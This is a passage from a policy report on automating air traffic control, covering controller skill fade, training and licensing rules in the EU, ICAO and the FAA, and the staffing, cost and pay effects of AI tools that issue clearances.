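These percentages come from a simulation with invented settings. Evidence that skills fade under automation supports the general idea, but Gan and Gan acknowledge that it does not isolate the mechanism. If the false-alarm limit is below about 2.3 percent, a better tool can also make human skill more valuable, rather than less, over some range. This matters for controllers because even a 5 percent false-alarm rate would mean four needless interventions an hour if the machine issued 80 clearances an hour.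 The main result still holds at strict limits if the tool could catch at least half of the errors without skilled people, as any tool worth installing probably could.

Other simplifications probably make the model too optimistic for air traffic control. It leaves out situational awareness, so a skilled controller who has lost track of the traffic counts as fully prepared. It also ignores how long people take to respond. It assumes that errors are no more common during a failure, but a storm that causes the machine to fail would also make the traffic harder to manage. When an organisation loses its checking tool, it still has someone to do the work, but a controller whose machine fails has to start issuing the clearances.

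### Rotation, simulators or shared traffic

Nobody has compared the ways of keeping controllers in practice, so the choice rests on what each one exercises.

In rotation, controllers take turns on positions where they control traffic by hand. They practise the whole job on real aircraft, and the hours clearly count towards the legal minimum. But rotation works best while traffic is still light enough for people to handle. If automation let the other sectors take twice as many aircraft, the manual sectors would have to stay at today's levels, and a centre under pressure to reduce delays would be tempted to put them where traffic is light. Controllers would then practise on easier traffic than they might have to take back from the automation.

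Simulator refreshers can cover what rotation can't, including sudden takeovers in heavy traffic and failures too dangerous to create with real aircraft. Gan and Gan cite a medical education review in which simulation with deliberate practice worked better than traditional clinical training for specific skills, but they caution that designed exercises may not reproduce the variety of routine work. Refreshers also tend to be short and occasional. If they replaced rotation entirely, 100 controllers would need the same 1,400 hours a month in simulators, plus instructors.

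With shared traffic, the controller handles some flights by hand on every shift while the machine handles the rest, as in the Delft research. This gives the most regular practice, and controllers prefer to keep the complicated flights. But a controller who keeps only three aircraft out of 15 never has to track every pair at once, so shared traffic would maintain skill at solving conflicts better than skill at running a full sector.

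A provider would probably want rotation for the basic hours and simulators for takeovers, even if it also shared the traffic, because the three methods cover each other's gaps. It would also need records of who had controlled what by hand. The FAA encouraged airline pilots in 2013 to fly manually more often, but three years later government auditors found that it was not well placed to tell how often they did. European and UK providers already have to log each controller's hours on position and give them to the regulator on request, but the regulation doesn't require them to separate the hours spent controlling from the hours spent watching a machine.

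## How are licensing rules and competency standards being updated?

Licensing rules will determine whether hours spent monitoring an automated system count as practice, and whether controllers must prove that they can take over from it. In Europe, these questions involve both the EU's newly rewritten rules on controller training and the rules on AI in aviation that EASA is now writing. IFATCA sends one representative to the licensing work and two different people to the AI work, according to Baumgartner (2026), in *Report of the Liaison Officer to SESAR and EASA*. The two sets of rules are similarly separate.

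### A request to ICAO

ICAO's competency framework has influence well beyond ICAO because other rule-makers copy it. The Dominican Republic requested an update for AI in *Need to Update the Competency Frameworks for Aviation Personnel* (2025), a three-page paper for ICAO's 2025 Assembly. Under its proposal, controllers, technicians who maintain air traffic equipment, and safety inspectors would all get the same two new sets of competencies, one in using AI and the other in managing projects.

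The Dominican Republic argued in two sentences that the AI competencies would allow better data interpretation, predictive maintenance, dynamic airspace management and decisions based on big data, improving safety and efficiency and reducing costs. It did not define a competency or list any behaviours. Predictive maintenance is a job for technicians, and none of the four examples involves a controller judging a machine's clearance or taking back control of traffic from it.

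The request was only that the Assembly invite ICAO's secretariat to consider setting up a working group, which would review the guidance and amend it if money was available. Even if the Assembly had agreed in full, the working group would have come first and a standard some years later.

Such a committee should write separate AI competencies for controllers, technicians and inspectors. A controller may have 40 seconds to correct a wrong turn, a technician may have weeks to notice that a machine's predictions are getting worse, and an inspector has to judge whether the provider has organised the work of both properly. A single AI competency broad enough for all three jobs would be too vague for an assessor to use on any of them.

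### The EU makes ICAO's list compulsory

ICAO leaves competency-based training optional, but *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2143* (2025) makes it compulsory in the EU from 1 January 2029. The European Commission was responding to a shortage of controllers, which limits how much traffic Europe can handle, and it wanted students to leave every training organisation with the same standard of competence.

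At the end of basic training, students must consistently show seven of ICAO's ten competencies. In rating training, they must also show the other three, which are managing non-routine situations, solving problems and managing workload. Assessors must observe each person several times in different contexts, and every training organisation needs a way to check that its assessors judge the same performance in the same way.

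The regulation contains nothing about AI or automation. EASA's *Executive Director Decision 2026/004/R* (2026) provides detailed guidance on how to comply, but the guidance is not binding, so organisations can comply in other ways. According to EASA's summary page, *ED Decision 2026/004/R* (2026), the aim is to ensure that newly trained controllers can handle complex and dense traffic.

EASA's earlier draft, *AMC and GM to Commission Regulation (EU) 2015/340*, lists 20 observable behaviours for basic students, who should show every one that the circumstances call for. Two of them begin with issuing clearances. A student who could only approve a machine's clearances would fail, so anyone who later supervises a machine in the EU will first have learned to control traffic by hand.

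The draft describes tools mainly as things controllers use or monitor. Students training for a rating must monitor "the status of the ATC systems and equipment" and use suitable tools to find possible solutions to a problem. The behaviours for situational awareness, traffic management and conflict resolution do not include judging a clearance proposed by a machine. According to EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance (AMC) and Guidance Material (GM)*, a list of such documents, the syllabus for initial training fills 172 of the 248 pages of the final guidance on controller training. But in a draft of the basic syllabus, EASA only renumbered "human factors" and "equipment and systems", the two subjects where AI would fit best, without changing their content.

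EASA could address this gap without waiting for a new law. The ten competencies are in the regulation, which the Commission has to amend, but the behaviours are in guidance issued by EASA's executive director. After consulting, EASA could add a behaviour such as "decides whether a clearance proposed by the system is safe" under conflict resolution. The Commission also set the ten competencies as a minimum, so training organisations can assess others.

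### What happens when a centre installs an AI tool

Until somebody adds such a behaviour, the provisions most likely to reach a controller who works with AI are those on conversion training. Suppose a centre installs a tool that proposes turns for the controller to approve. Under the regulation, the process would run as follows:

1. The provider's safety assessment of the change establishes whether controllers need training.
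2. If they do, a training organisation designs a course, including its length, its method and the form of the exam or assessment.
3. The regulator approves the course.
4. Controllers complete it before they work with the tool on live traffic.
5. If the change leads to a new unit endorsement, each controller also has to pass an assessment for that.

A test with planted failures would fit this process well, because the draft guidance recommends assessing conversion training mainly in simulators or other offline settings. But a centre could satisfy the regulation with a short course and a written exam if its regulator agreed. How much a controller has to prove therefore depends on the provider's safety assessment and on how much the regulator demands.

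The competence assessments that controllers must pass to keep a unit endorsement would be less suited to controllers who supervise AI. In its draft, EASA prefers "continuous assessment", in which an assessor judges the controller's normal work on live traffic over a period. The assessor would have little to judge when a machine issues the clearances.

The draft's oral interviews would help more. In these, the assessor describes a situation that did not come up and asks what the controller would do and why. An assessor could pick an aircraft that the machine has just turned and ask what the conflict was. The answer would show whether the controller had been following the traffic.

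Parts of the new rules already apply.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2026 | Definitions of remote learning and virtual classrooms; revised wording on minimum hours; current and former military controllers may teach on simulators with authorisation |
| June 2026 | EASA's guidance on setting minimum hours |
| 1 January 2029 | Competency-based training and assessment |
| 30 June 2029 | Deadline for finishing initial training that began before 2029 |

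The draft guidance on minimum hours does not settle whether supervision counts as practice. It recommends the same minimum for everyone who holds the same endorsement at a unit. If some controllers supervised a machine on most shifts while others worked by hand, the unit could not ask the first group for extra hours without departing from the guidance. It could still define the minimum for everyone as hours of manual control.

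The rules on virtual training grew out of the pandemic and allow students, instructors and assessors to be in different places. Controllers could learn remotely how an automated system works and where it tends to go wrong, but they would still need a simulator to practise taking over from it.

A timing error made one small change to these rules unusable. The provision on military controllers took effect in May 2026, but the one that lets national authorities issue the authorisations was not due to apply until 2029. A committee of member states has approved a draft correction, according to *Flygelederforordningen 2015* (2026), a page on Europalov, a Norwegian site that follows EU law.

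### EASA's proposed rules on AI

On 10 November 2025, EASA proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Unmanned Airspace reported that the consultation would last three months and that the proposal covers AI that assists people (EASA's level 1) and AI that works in a team with them (level 2). The regulatory team at training company CAE told Halldale that the proposal sets general requirements and does not amend the rules for any one part of aviation. Controllers' licences therefore stay the same for now.

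EASA planned a second proposal for 2026, which would add the general requirements to the rules for each part of aviation. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) listed its recent work up to September. The list includes the first proposal, still as a proposal, and a third version of EASA's guidance paper on AI, proposed in June, but not the second proposal.

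EASA wants the human role to be "clear and workable", with training, responsibilities, alerts, and ways to override the system and recover from its failures. It says that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask an applicant, among other questions, whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

Asking whether the supervisor's role is realistic could do more for safety than a licensing rule. A licence exam tests one person, and a provider can respond to a failure by retraining that person or choosing another. A regulator who examined the role itself could find that hardly anyone would be good enough to do it. If a level 3 design left the supervisor only 40 seconds to correct a wrong turn gently, the regulator could send the design back. However, EASA's paper gives no threshold for "realistic", and without evidence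 from simulators, applicants and regulators could argue about the word indefinitely.

EASA is also aware that skills fade. Slides it presented in November 2025, which ICAO has put online, list "risk of de-skilling" and "adapt the training to AI" among the items in its guidance, but neither item specifies a number of hours or a test. When EASA surveyed aviation professionals about the ethics of AI, they worried about losing knowledge and abilities to it, and a strong majority wanted robust oversight by regulators.

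EASA's approach could also affect the tools used to assess controllers. An AI tool needs formal qualification if an organisation relies on its output for a safety-related activity without a full, independent check, but it may not need qualification if someone does that check. The Maastricht centre plans to have AI draft its assessment reports, so whether that software needs qualification would depend on whether assessors really check the drafts before signing them.

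### Does the AI Act reach the control room?

The AI Act's requirement that people oversee high-risk systems applies to air traffic control indirectly. Article 108 amended the EU's basic law on aviation safety so that aviation rules on safety-related AI must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account. EASA wrote its November 2025 proposal in response to those requirements. Once EASA's rules are final, providers will meet the oversight requirement by following them, and controllers will meet it through the training their provider has promised.

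The EU AI Act's duty on AI literacy is separate from its high-risk requirements. The version passed in 2024 requires any organisation that uses AI at work to take steps to make sure its staff understand it well enough. This is broad enough to cover an air navigation service provider, but it adds no exam or licence entry, and the EU has since revised the Act. The duty would be a weak basis for a competency standard anyway, because a controller could know a great deal about machine learning and still miss an aircraft climbing into another's path.

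### What the controllers' federation wants

IFATCA's *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machines System working group* (2026) sets out its general position while EASA works on its rules. IFATCA objects to systems that handle routine work and leave rare, difficult situations to people. It wants controllers to stay active in the core tasks of control at all times, with the machine recommending and explaining. It also wants designers to plan for failure, with clear modes, fallback procedures and training in working with degraded equipment.

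If controllers always stay in the loop, as IFATCA wants, they have to judge the automation's proposals and cope with failing tools, but they rarely have to rebuild their picture of the traffic from nothing. That skill becomes essential in SESAR's later stages, when controllers may have to take over suddenly. A standard that covers sudden takeovers would therefore accept a way of working that IFATCA opposes, but a standard that omits them would not prepare controllers for levels 3 and 4.

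IFATCA reports that controllers want training to help them understand the recommendations they receive, but do not want to learn how the machine is programmed. IFATCA also wants controllers to help define training needs before a tool goes into service, because they often first see a tool in the simulator phase.

Professional bodies can change EASA's guidance when they take part in the discussions. Baumgartner describes a recent task force on controllers' fatigue, where EASA pushed for guidance that went against IFATCA's policy on working conditions. IFATCA and two European trade union bodies got some of the proposals adjusted. The task force dealt with fatigue in general, but one of the limits it discussed, the longest time a controller may work without a break, will matter to people who spend a shift watching for rare faults.

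### A licence for the system or for the airspace?

Some organisations want to replace sector-specific endorsements with a system-based licence, which would certify a controller to operate a certain type of air traffic management system. The system would supply the local geography, procedures and traffic patterns, so a controller could move between areas with much less training. Providers have reason to favour the idea because controllers are in short supply, and SESAR's roadmap sets a similar direction.

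In 2024, IFATCA adopted a provisional policy against licences that authorise controllers to work "based solely on" the automation, equipment or systems they use, on the grounds that such licences give too little weight to the controller's own skills and knowledge. IFATCA's *System-Based Licence Policy Review* (2025) proposed making the policy permanent. The word "solely" leaves room for a compromise, in which controllers qualify on a system and then pass a shorter local course for each area.

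IFATCA's argument relies on tacit knowledge, which people gain from experience and find hard to put into words, such as where conflicts tend to appear. Computer systems contain this knowledge only if someone has noticed it and written it down. IFATCA also cites skill fade and system failures.

Its examples of failures support the argument only in part. In August 2023, a NATS system shut down after it received a flight plan containing two places with the same name, and staff had to process flight plans by hand. About 2,000 flights were cancelled. A year later, Brașov airport in Romania, which controllers run remotely by video, closed overnight after losing the picture. Local knowledge did not keep traffic moving in either case, because the controllers for Brașov couldn't see the airport and NATS staff couldn't process flight plans fast enough by hand. These cases better support having backup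 systems and limiting traffic quickly. Local knowledge would matter more in a failure that took away the machine's advice but left the radar and radio working.

The EU has kept controllers' licences tied to places. Under the new regulation, providers still have to record each controller's hours by sector, group of sectors or working position. Assessors for a unit endorsement must normally have held the same endorsement and worked with it for at least a year. A system-based licence would need a change in the law.

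### How the FAA described its academy graduates

In the United States, nobody had defined what trainees should be able to do when they leave the FAA's academy in Oklahoma City for their first control facility. *Development of the FAA Air Traffic Controller Academy Graduate Competency Model* (Cole, LaRose and colleagues, 2025) describes how the agency and a contractor wrote a definition.

The team read lesson plans and existing competency models, visited the academy in February 2024 to watch classes and simulations, and drafted a list of competencies. In June, a few instructors and evaluators with long careers in the FAA revised the draft in online workshops. For example, they moved situational awareness from the technical competencies to the core competencies that every trainee shares.

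The next step was a job-analysis survey, in which people who know the work rate how important each part of it is. In September, the FAA invited all 29 of its own instructors and evaluators, and 21 answered at least some of the questions. The team removed four sets of answers, leaving 17. Respondents rated how important each competency was at four stages of training, from 0 ("not needed") to 5, and how proficient a trainee had to be. The team then wrote descriptions of performance at each level and revised them in further workshops.

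A competency stayed in the model if no more than 10 percent of respondents called it unnecessary at the last stage of training and its average importance rating was at least 3. With 17 respondents, two "unnecessary" votes would have removed a competency. Instructors rated the technical competencies only for towers or only for en-route control, and in any group of nine or fewer, one vote would have been enough. Every competency passed. That may mean the draft was good, but Cole and colleagues warn that such small samples limit the conclusions.

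The method describes present training well but would be unlikely to identify skills for overseeing automation. The draft was based on what the academy already taught, and the survey covered what mattered for passing the academy's own evaluation. No step addressed what controllers would need in ten years, so supervising a machine that issues clearances would have been included only if a lesson plan already covered it. That limitation is reasonable for a model of new graduates, but it would be serious if the method were used to write a standard for controllers who supervise automation.

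### Writing a standard for a job that hardly exists

The sensible order for adding supervision to a regulator's standards would be to analyse the job, draft behaviours, test them, train the assessors, and then write the rule. If the rule came first, it would require behaviours that nobody had tested, and assessors would have to apply them without knowing what good performance looks like.

Job analysis, the first step, is the hardest because it describes work that already exists. Analysts watch people do the job and ask experienced workers to rate its parts. No controllers have years of experience supervising a machine that separates aircraft, so analysts have nobody to watch and nobody qualified to give ratings. The FAA's survey let instructors answer "no basis to rate" when they had no experience at that stage of training, and the FAA's analysts discarded the one respondent who gave that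 answer throughout. If the FAA sent controllers the same survey about supervising a level 3 machine, they could honestly give only that answer.

European researchers have tried to get around this by asking experts to imagine the job, but people can disagree about what an imagined job demands, as Eißfeldt's two rounds of ratings showed. Two other approaches would give analysts something real to observe.

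One way to develop competency standards for supervising AI is to study the closest existing job, on-the-job instruction. Analysts could record what instructors look at, what makes them step in and how early they do so. The match is imperfect because trainees make mistakes far more often than an approved machine would, and instructors can often guess what a trainee is thinking.

The other approach is to simulate the job and analyse what people do. A research project called EHRA is studying how the human role changes as automation supports it. It started in June 2026, with IFATCA as a partner, and is due to last 30 months. Analysts would have to repeat some of the simulator work for each machine, because one like Mallard would be easier to follow than one like Falcon.

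The draft behaviours would then need a trial at one or two units. Two assessors would score the same controllers separately, and the controllers would also face planted failures. If the assessors disagree about a behaviour, its description needs rewriting. If controllers with high scores catch no more failures than those with low scores, the behaviours measure the wrong thing. A unit in the EU could run such a trial as part of conversion training, with its regulator's approval.

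Training assessors poses a smaller version of the same problem. The EU requires assessors to have a year's experience with the endorsement they examine, so nobody would qualify to assess a new one. In exceptional situations, the regulation allows temporary authorisations for up to a year, based on a safety analysis. The first assessors of controllers who supervise AI would therefore probably be controllers with long experience of manual work and very little of supervision.

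These updates take a long time. The FAA took 16 months from its first visit to publish a model of a job that people already do. The EU's new training rules mostly write down competencies ICAO had already defined, but will take about six years from EASA's consultation 2023-02 to full application in 2029. SESAR wants controllers to approve a machine's clearances by 2035. If rules for that job also take six years, EASA would have to consult on them in 2029, just after EHRA is due to finish. Providers that install such tools before the rules apply would have to rely on guidance and their own approved training schemes, so the most useful behaviours to write first would be those that EASA or a single unit could adopt without new legislation.

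## What does the change mean for staffing, training costs and pay?

Providers have reasons to install automation before the rules are ready. Many have too few controllers, and new ones take years to train.

In *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026*, the FAA says it needs 12,563 certified controllers. In April 2026 it had about 11,000, with another 4,000 in training. About 1,000 of those trainees were experienced controllers who had moved to another facility and had to requalify there. The FAA aimed to hire 2,200 trainees in fiscal year 2026, 2,300 in 2027 and 2,400 in 2028. It beat its 2026 goal by hiring a record 2,235, according to AVweb's *FAA, NATCA Agree To 2.8% Controller Pay Increase*.

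Many FAA recruits will never control traffic alone. Of the 1,711 people the FAA expected to lose in 2026, 743 would leave during academy training and 208 during training at a facility, while only 215 would retire. The FAA calls training capacity the main constraint on growth.

Overtime fills much of the staffing gap. It cost the FAA $259 million in fiscal 2025, up from $53 million in 2013. Cooper's *FAA slashes hiring target, saying it can keep the skies safe* cites a National Academies of Sciences figure of 2.2 million overtime hours in 2024. If a controller works about 195 eight-hour shifts a year, those hours equal the work of roughly 1,400 people, close to the whole shortfall.

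### Why the American target fell

The FAA's previous target was 14,633. Most of the cut seems to come from a lower "availability factor", which is roughly how many controllers the FAA must employ for each one it needs on shift, given days off, leave and training. The FAA reduced this factor from 2.14 to 1.87. If the old target used the old factor, that change alone would lower the target to about 12,800.

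The FAA also expects better rosters to help. Local managers now draw them up by hand, and the agency thinks scheduling software could raise controllers' average time on position from four hours of an eight-hour shift to more than five. At about 4.6 hours, 11,000 controllers would do the work of 12,563 working four. Controllers averaged 4.7 hours in 2008, so the goal is plausible.

None of this requires a machine that separates aircraft, and neither does the SMART planning tool. Dave Riley, a retired controller, told KUNR that the tool was no "cure all" for the staffing shortage.

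Flying reports that the controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), had no say in the new target and disputes the model behind it. The FAA's figures partly support both sides. Traffic is 16 percent below its 2000 level, while the workforce is only 3 percent smaller, which suggests that the FAA could use its people better. But in September 2025 New York's approach facility had 112 certified controllers against a target of 160, while DeKalb-Peachtree Tower near Atlanta had 17 against a target of 13. Improving the national total would not help New York unless controllers could move there and qualify.

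### Europe's shortage and its price

European providers had 17,584 controllers working traffic in 2024, according to Eurocontrol's *High-level Summary Report on Preliminary ACE 2024 Data* (2025). The number of controllers grew by 1.4 percent from the year before, while traffic grew by 5.5 percent. Delays that year cost airlines and other airspace users an estimated €3.9 billion, the highest on record and more than the €3.46 billion that providers spent employing those controllers.

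Only part of that delay comes from a lack of controllers. Eurocontrol's *European Aviation Overview 2025* (2026) attributes 58 percent of en-route delay in 2025 to capacity and staffing and 28 percent to weather. The average en-route delay was 1.7 minutes per flight, against a target of 0.9. As in America, the delay is concentrated in certain places. France accounted for 36 percent of the total, and Marseille was the worst centre at 2.6 minutes per flight.

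Delays have been falling without machines that issue clearances. By mid-July 2026, en-route delay was 20 percent lower than a year earlier despite 1.1 percent more traffic, which Eurocontrol (2026) credits to coordination between its network managers and the providers. Its Maastricht centre more than halved its summer delays (Orban, 2026). Traffic growth will put pressure on these gains, but perhaps more slowly than the industry suggests. Eurocontrol forecasts growth of 2.1 percent a year until 2032, according to UA.News' *Eurocontrol cuts Europe's 2026 air traffic forecast by 110,000 flights*. At that rate, European traffic would take 33 years to double, whereas CANSO expects world traffic to more than double by 2045.

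The providers differ widely in how much traffic each controller handles. Eurocontrol measures traffic in "composite flight-hours", which combine hours of en-route flight with airport movements. The last column of this table shows the cost of an hour's work divided by the traffic handled in that hour.

| Provider, 2024 | Flight-hours per controller-hour | Employment cost per controller-hour | Controller cost per flight-hour |
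|---|---|---|---|
| European average | 0.98 | €152 | €155 |
| Maastricht | 2.23 | €375 | €168 |
| NATS (UK) | 1.19 | €171 | €144 |
| DFS (Germany) | 1.03 | €276 | €268 |
| Albcontrol (Albania) | 1.27 | €64 | €50 |

Maastricht's controllers handle more than twice the average traffic per hour, but they cost slightly more than average per flight-hour because their time is more expensive. Higher productivity therefore does not necessarily lower costs. Maastricht handles only upper airspace, so it is not a fair comparison for a provider that also runs airport towers.

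Controllers account for only a third of providers' costs. Cutting their hours by a tenth would save providers across Europe about €346 million a year, or 3.3 percent of their total costs, before the cost of the automation and the technicians to maintain it. Higher capacity would bring a larger gain, because each controller could handle more flights and airlines would lose less to delays.

### Four ways to use fewer controllers

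A provider could staff each sector with one controller instead of two by replacing the planning controller with software. DLR's small simulation trial suggests that this is workable at moderate traffic, but the provider would have to find someone to help when the software failed.

Automation could also give each controller a larger area. Redrawing sectors leads to high training costs because controllers specialise in their own sectors and take several years to qualify on new ones, according to *Automatic Airspace Sectorisation* (2013), a survey of redrawing methods. Controllers with larger areas would also have to take back control of more aircraft at once when the automation fails.

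A third option is to tie controllers less closely to particular sectors. ATC Network's *Beyond rigid endorsements* describes controllers who stay on nearly empty sectors while other sectors are overloaded, because they lack the endorsement for the busy ones. Suppose one group of sectors needs ten controllers in the morning and six in the afternoon, and a second group needs six and then ten. With separate endorsements, the centre needs 20 people on duty over the day, but it would need 16 if everyone could work both groups.

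The SESAR project IFAV3 aims to lower the barriers that stop controllers from holding more endorsements, using new tools and procedures to make up for what they don't know about a sector, according to CORDIS's *Increased Flexibility of ATCO Validations*. In an earlier phase, described in NATS's *Shaping controller validations of the future* (2022), controllers qualified for a type of sector and could work any sector of that type. DLR is developing algorithms that estimate a controller's skills from the traffic they have handled and compare those skills with what a sector will demand at a given time. It planned to validate this at Maastricht by the end of 2025. NATS is also exploring whether more automation could lead to more generic endorsements, according to *Collaborating to increase flexibility of controller validations* (2024).

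The financial evidence is thin. According to its description on CORDIS, the project would save "Millions of Euros" a year in the European Union. Even tens of millions would be less than 1 percent of European providers' €10.5 billion in annual costs, not counting any reduction in delay. Some of the savings would be offset because a controller with more endorsements has to stay in practice on more sectors. The tools also make up for missing local knowledge only while they are working. But one clear advantage of IFAV3 over the other options is that some of its benefits could arrive while people still issue every clearance.

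The fourth saving is shorter training. The FAA says in its press release on the plan (2026) that advanced simulators can cut training times for new controllers by up to 27 percent. If the same cut applied to the 1,000 experienced controllers who are requalifying, about 270 fewer of them would be requalifying at any given time. The 27 percent figure is an upper limit for new controllers, so this is only a rough indication of what a shorter local course could save.

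Supervising AI would require additional training. If all 17,584 controllers in Europe sat the ten-hour exam with 59 planted failures, spread over three years, their time would cost about €27 million. That is €9 million a year, or about a quarter of 1 percent of what providers spend on employing them. Instructors and simulators would cost extra, but keeping people ready to take over costs far more.

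### An illustration: ten sectors and a standby team

This example is invented, apart from the FAA's figures of four hours on position per shift and 1.87 controllers employed for each one on duty.

A centre runs ten sectors for 16 hours a day with two controllers at each, so it has 20 positions to fill. Each position needs four controllers a day at four hours each. Multiplying that by 1.87 gives about 7.5 people on the payroll per position, or 150 in all. The centre then installs a machine that issues the clearances, with one supervising controller per sector.

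| Step | Positions to fill | Controllers employed |
|---|---|---|
| Today, two controllers per sector | 20 | 150 |
| One supervisor per sector | 10 | 75 |
| Two of the ten sectors stay manual, with two controllers each | 12 | 90 |
| One standby controller for every two supervised sectors | 16 | 120 |
| Four extra simulator days a year for everyone | 16 | 122 |

The saving falls from half the workforce to just under a fifth. At the European average of about €197,000 a year per controller, the annual saving drops from €14.8 million to €5.5 million, and the centre must pay for the machine out of that. The two manual sectors would give each controller about 16 hours of practice a month, slightly more than the 14 hours Procter and Rouncefield give for the UK, but only if hours worked as a planner count.

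Staffing depends most on the number of standby controllers. The centre would need 107 people if it had one standby controller for every four supervised sectors, but with one for every supervised sector it would need 153, three more than today. A machine that failed gradually would need fewer standby controllers, so designing it that way would save money.

Controllers who are in the building but off position would be of little use as a reserve in a sudden failure, because they would arrive without a picture of the traffic. In 2025 the FAA's controllers spent an average of 2.3 hours per shift available but neither on position nor on other duties. If the centre could call on them, it would not need a separate standby team and could manage with about 92 people. But the FAA also wants to turn that spare time into time on position, and it can't use the same hours both to close the staffing gap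 and as a reserve for failures.

Even a saving of a fifth would exceed the FAA's shortfall, which is about 12 percent of its target. However, the example assumes traffic stays at today's level. A centre that used the machine to double its traffic would need either far more staff in reserve or a way to clear the airspace quickly.

### Pay when the job is mostly watching

No centre has moved its controllers to monitoring, so there is no direct evidence of how the change would affect their pay. The European figures suggest that productivity has little to do with pay. Albania's controllers rank third among 38 providers for traffic handled per hour, but their time costs less than half the average.

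The shortage of controllers may matter more for pay. In 2024 Hungary's provider had unexpected staffing problems and very long delays, and its spending on controllers rose by 37.4 percent. The next year, Hungary's capacity and staffing delays fell by 87 percent. The spending could include overtime and new staff as well as higher pay, so this does not show that better pay solved the problem, but it does show how much a provider will spend when it runs short of controllers. If automation ended the shortage, controllers would lose much of the bargaining power it gives them.

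Controllers could still argue that they should be paid for responsibility and readiness, however many clearances they issue. The FAA already pays for experience. In fiscal 2025 it spent about $12.3 million on bonuses that persuaded nearly 400 staff to stay after they could have retired, or about $31,000 each. The first controllers to supervise AI would probably come from this group, since they have the most practice at controlling by hand.

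For now, American negotiations are more about scheduling than AI. Controllers received a 2.8 percent pay rise in October 2026, which Congress had tied to greater efficiency. In return, facilities will track employees' time, and managers and union representatives will write scheduling guidelines based on expected traffic.

NATCA's president, Nick Daniels, wants more of the modernisation money to go to controllers' pay and working conditions. In *Union says don't forget controllers in air traffic revamp* (Hurt, 2026), he says an earlier $30 billion funding request contained nothing extra for them. He also points to the outage of 13 November, when controllers had to land 3,500 aircraft safely while radios and radar cut in and out. The outage is good evidence for keeping skilled people on duty, but weaker evidence of how people would cope if they had been supervising a machine, because these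 controllers were already handling the traffic themselves when the equipment faltered.

NATCA does not speak for every controller. More than 400 people identifying themselves as FAA controllers told the Washington Examiner that the system was at breaking point. *Hundreds of air traffic controllers come out against FAA and NATCA* (Giaritelli, 2026) presents them as critics of both the union and the agency. CANSO, which represents employers, lists job security among the subjects that need open discussion.

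Automation might make it easier to recruit controllers. Cheryl Chen, a controller in Taiwan and an IFATCA vice-president, says in NATS's *What does a job in aviation look like in 10-15 years?* that long and irregular shifts put young people off, and that AI could make the work more attractive by taking on some of the workload. The effect would depend on which tasks it took on. If AI could handle quiet night traffic alone, centres could drop the least popular shifts, but if someone still had to stay awake to watch it, the night shift would remain and become duller.

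### What trainees would learn on

Trainees begin with simple traffic and move on to busier, more complicated work. Automation is likely to take over traffic in the same order, as the Maastricht developers plan for ARGOS. Trainees would then have to start live work on the most difficult traffic.

Trainees would get less practice if they handled only the 22 percent of flights that controllers kept in the Delft simulation. They would need about four and a half times as many hours to work the same number of aircraft. These flights are harder, so each would probably teach more, but beginners may not be able to handle them yet.

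Providers would also lose some labour if they automated the easy sectors first, because those are the positions trainees can fill. In the United States, trainees work independently on the sectors they have qualified on while they learn the rest, and the FAA now counts trainees as a fraction of a certified controller when it measures its staffing.

Trainees could learn on the sectors that stay manual, but they would share them with qualified controllers, who need them for practice. In the illustration, the two manual sectors provide about 1,950 hours on position a month, and 122 controllers practising for 14 hours each use about 1,710 of them. Europe has roughly seven on-the-job trainees for every 100 controllers, so this centre would have about nine. The remaining time would give each trainee 26 hours a month, or about an hour and a half per shift. Keeping a third sector manual would solve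 this shortage and raise the workforce from 122 to 126.

Simulators could replace some of the missing routine traffic, and the FAA is installing tower simulators at 117 facilities. An instructor can repeat a situation in a simulator until the trainee has mastered it, but the trainee would still need live traffic to learn how pilots respond.

A provider that recruits fewer trainees now because it expects to need fewer controllers later risks a shortage. The FAA hired 1,362 fewer people than planned between 2013 and 2015, and its workforce shrank as a result. Automation projects also fail. Denmark's provider, Naviair, wrote off its remote tower project in 2024, which added €17.6 million to its costs that year. If a provider cut its intake and its new system was then five years late, it would have too few controllers and would need two or three years to train replacements.
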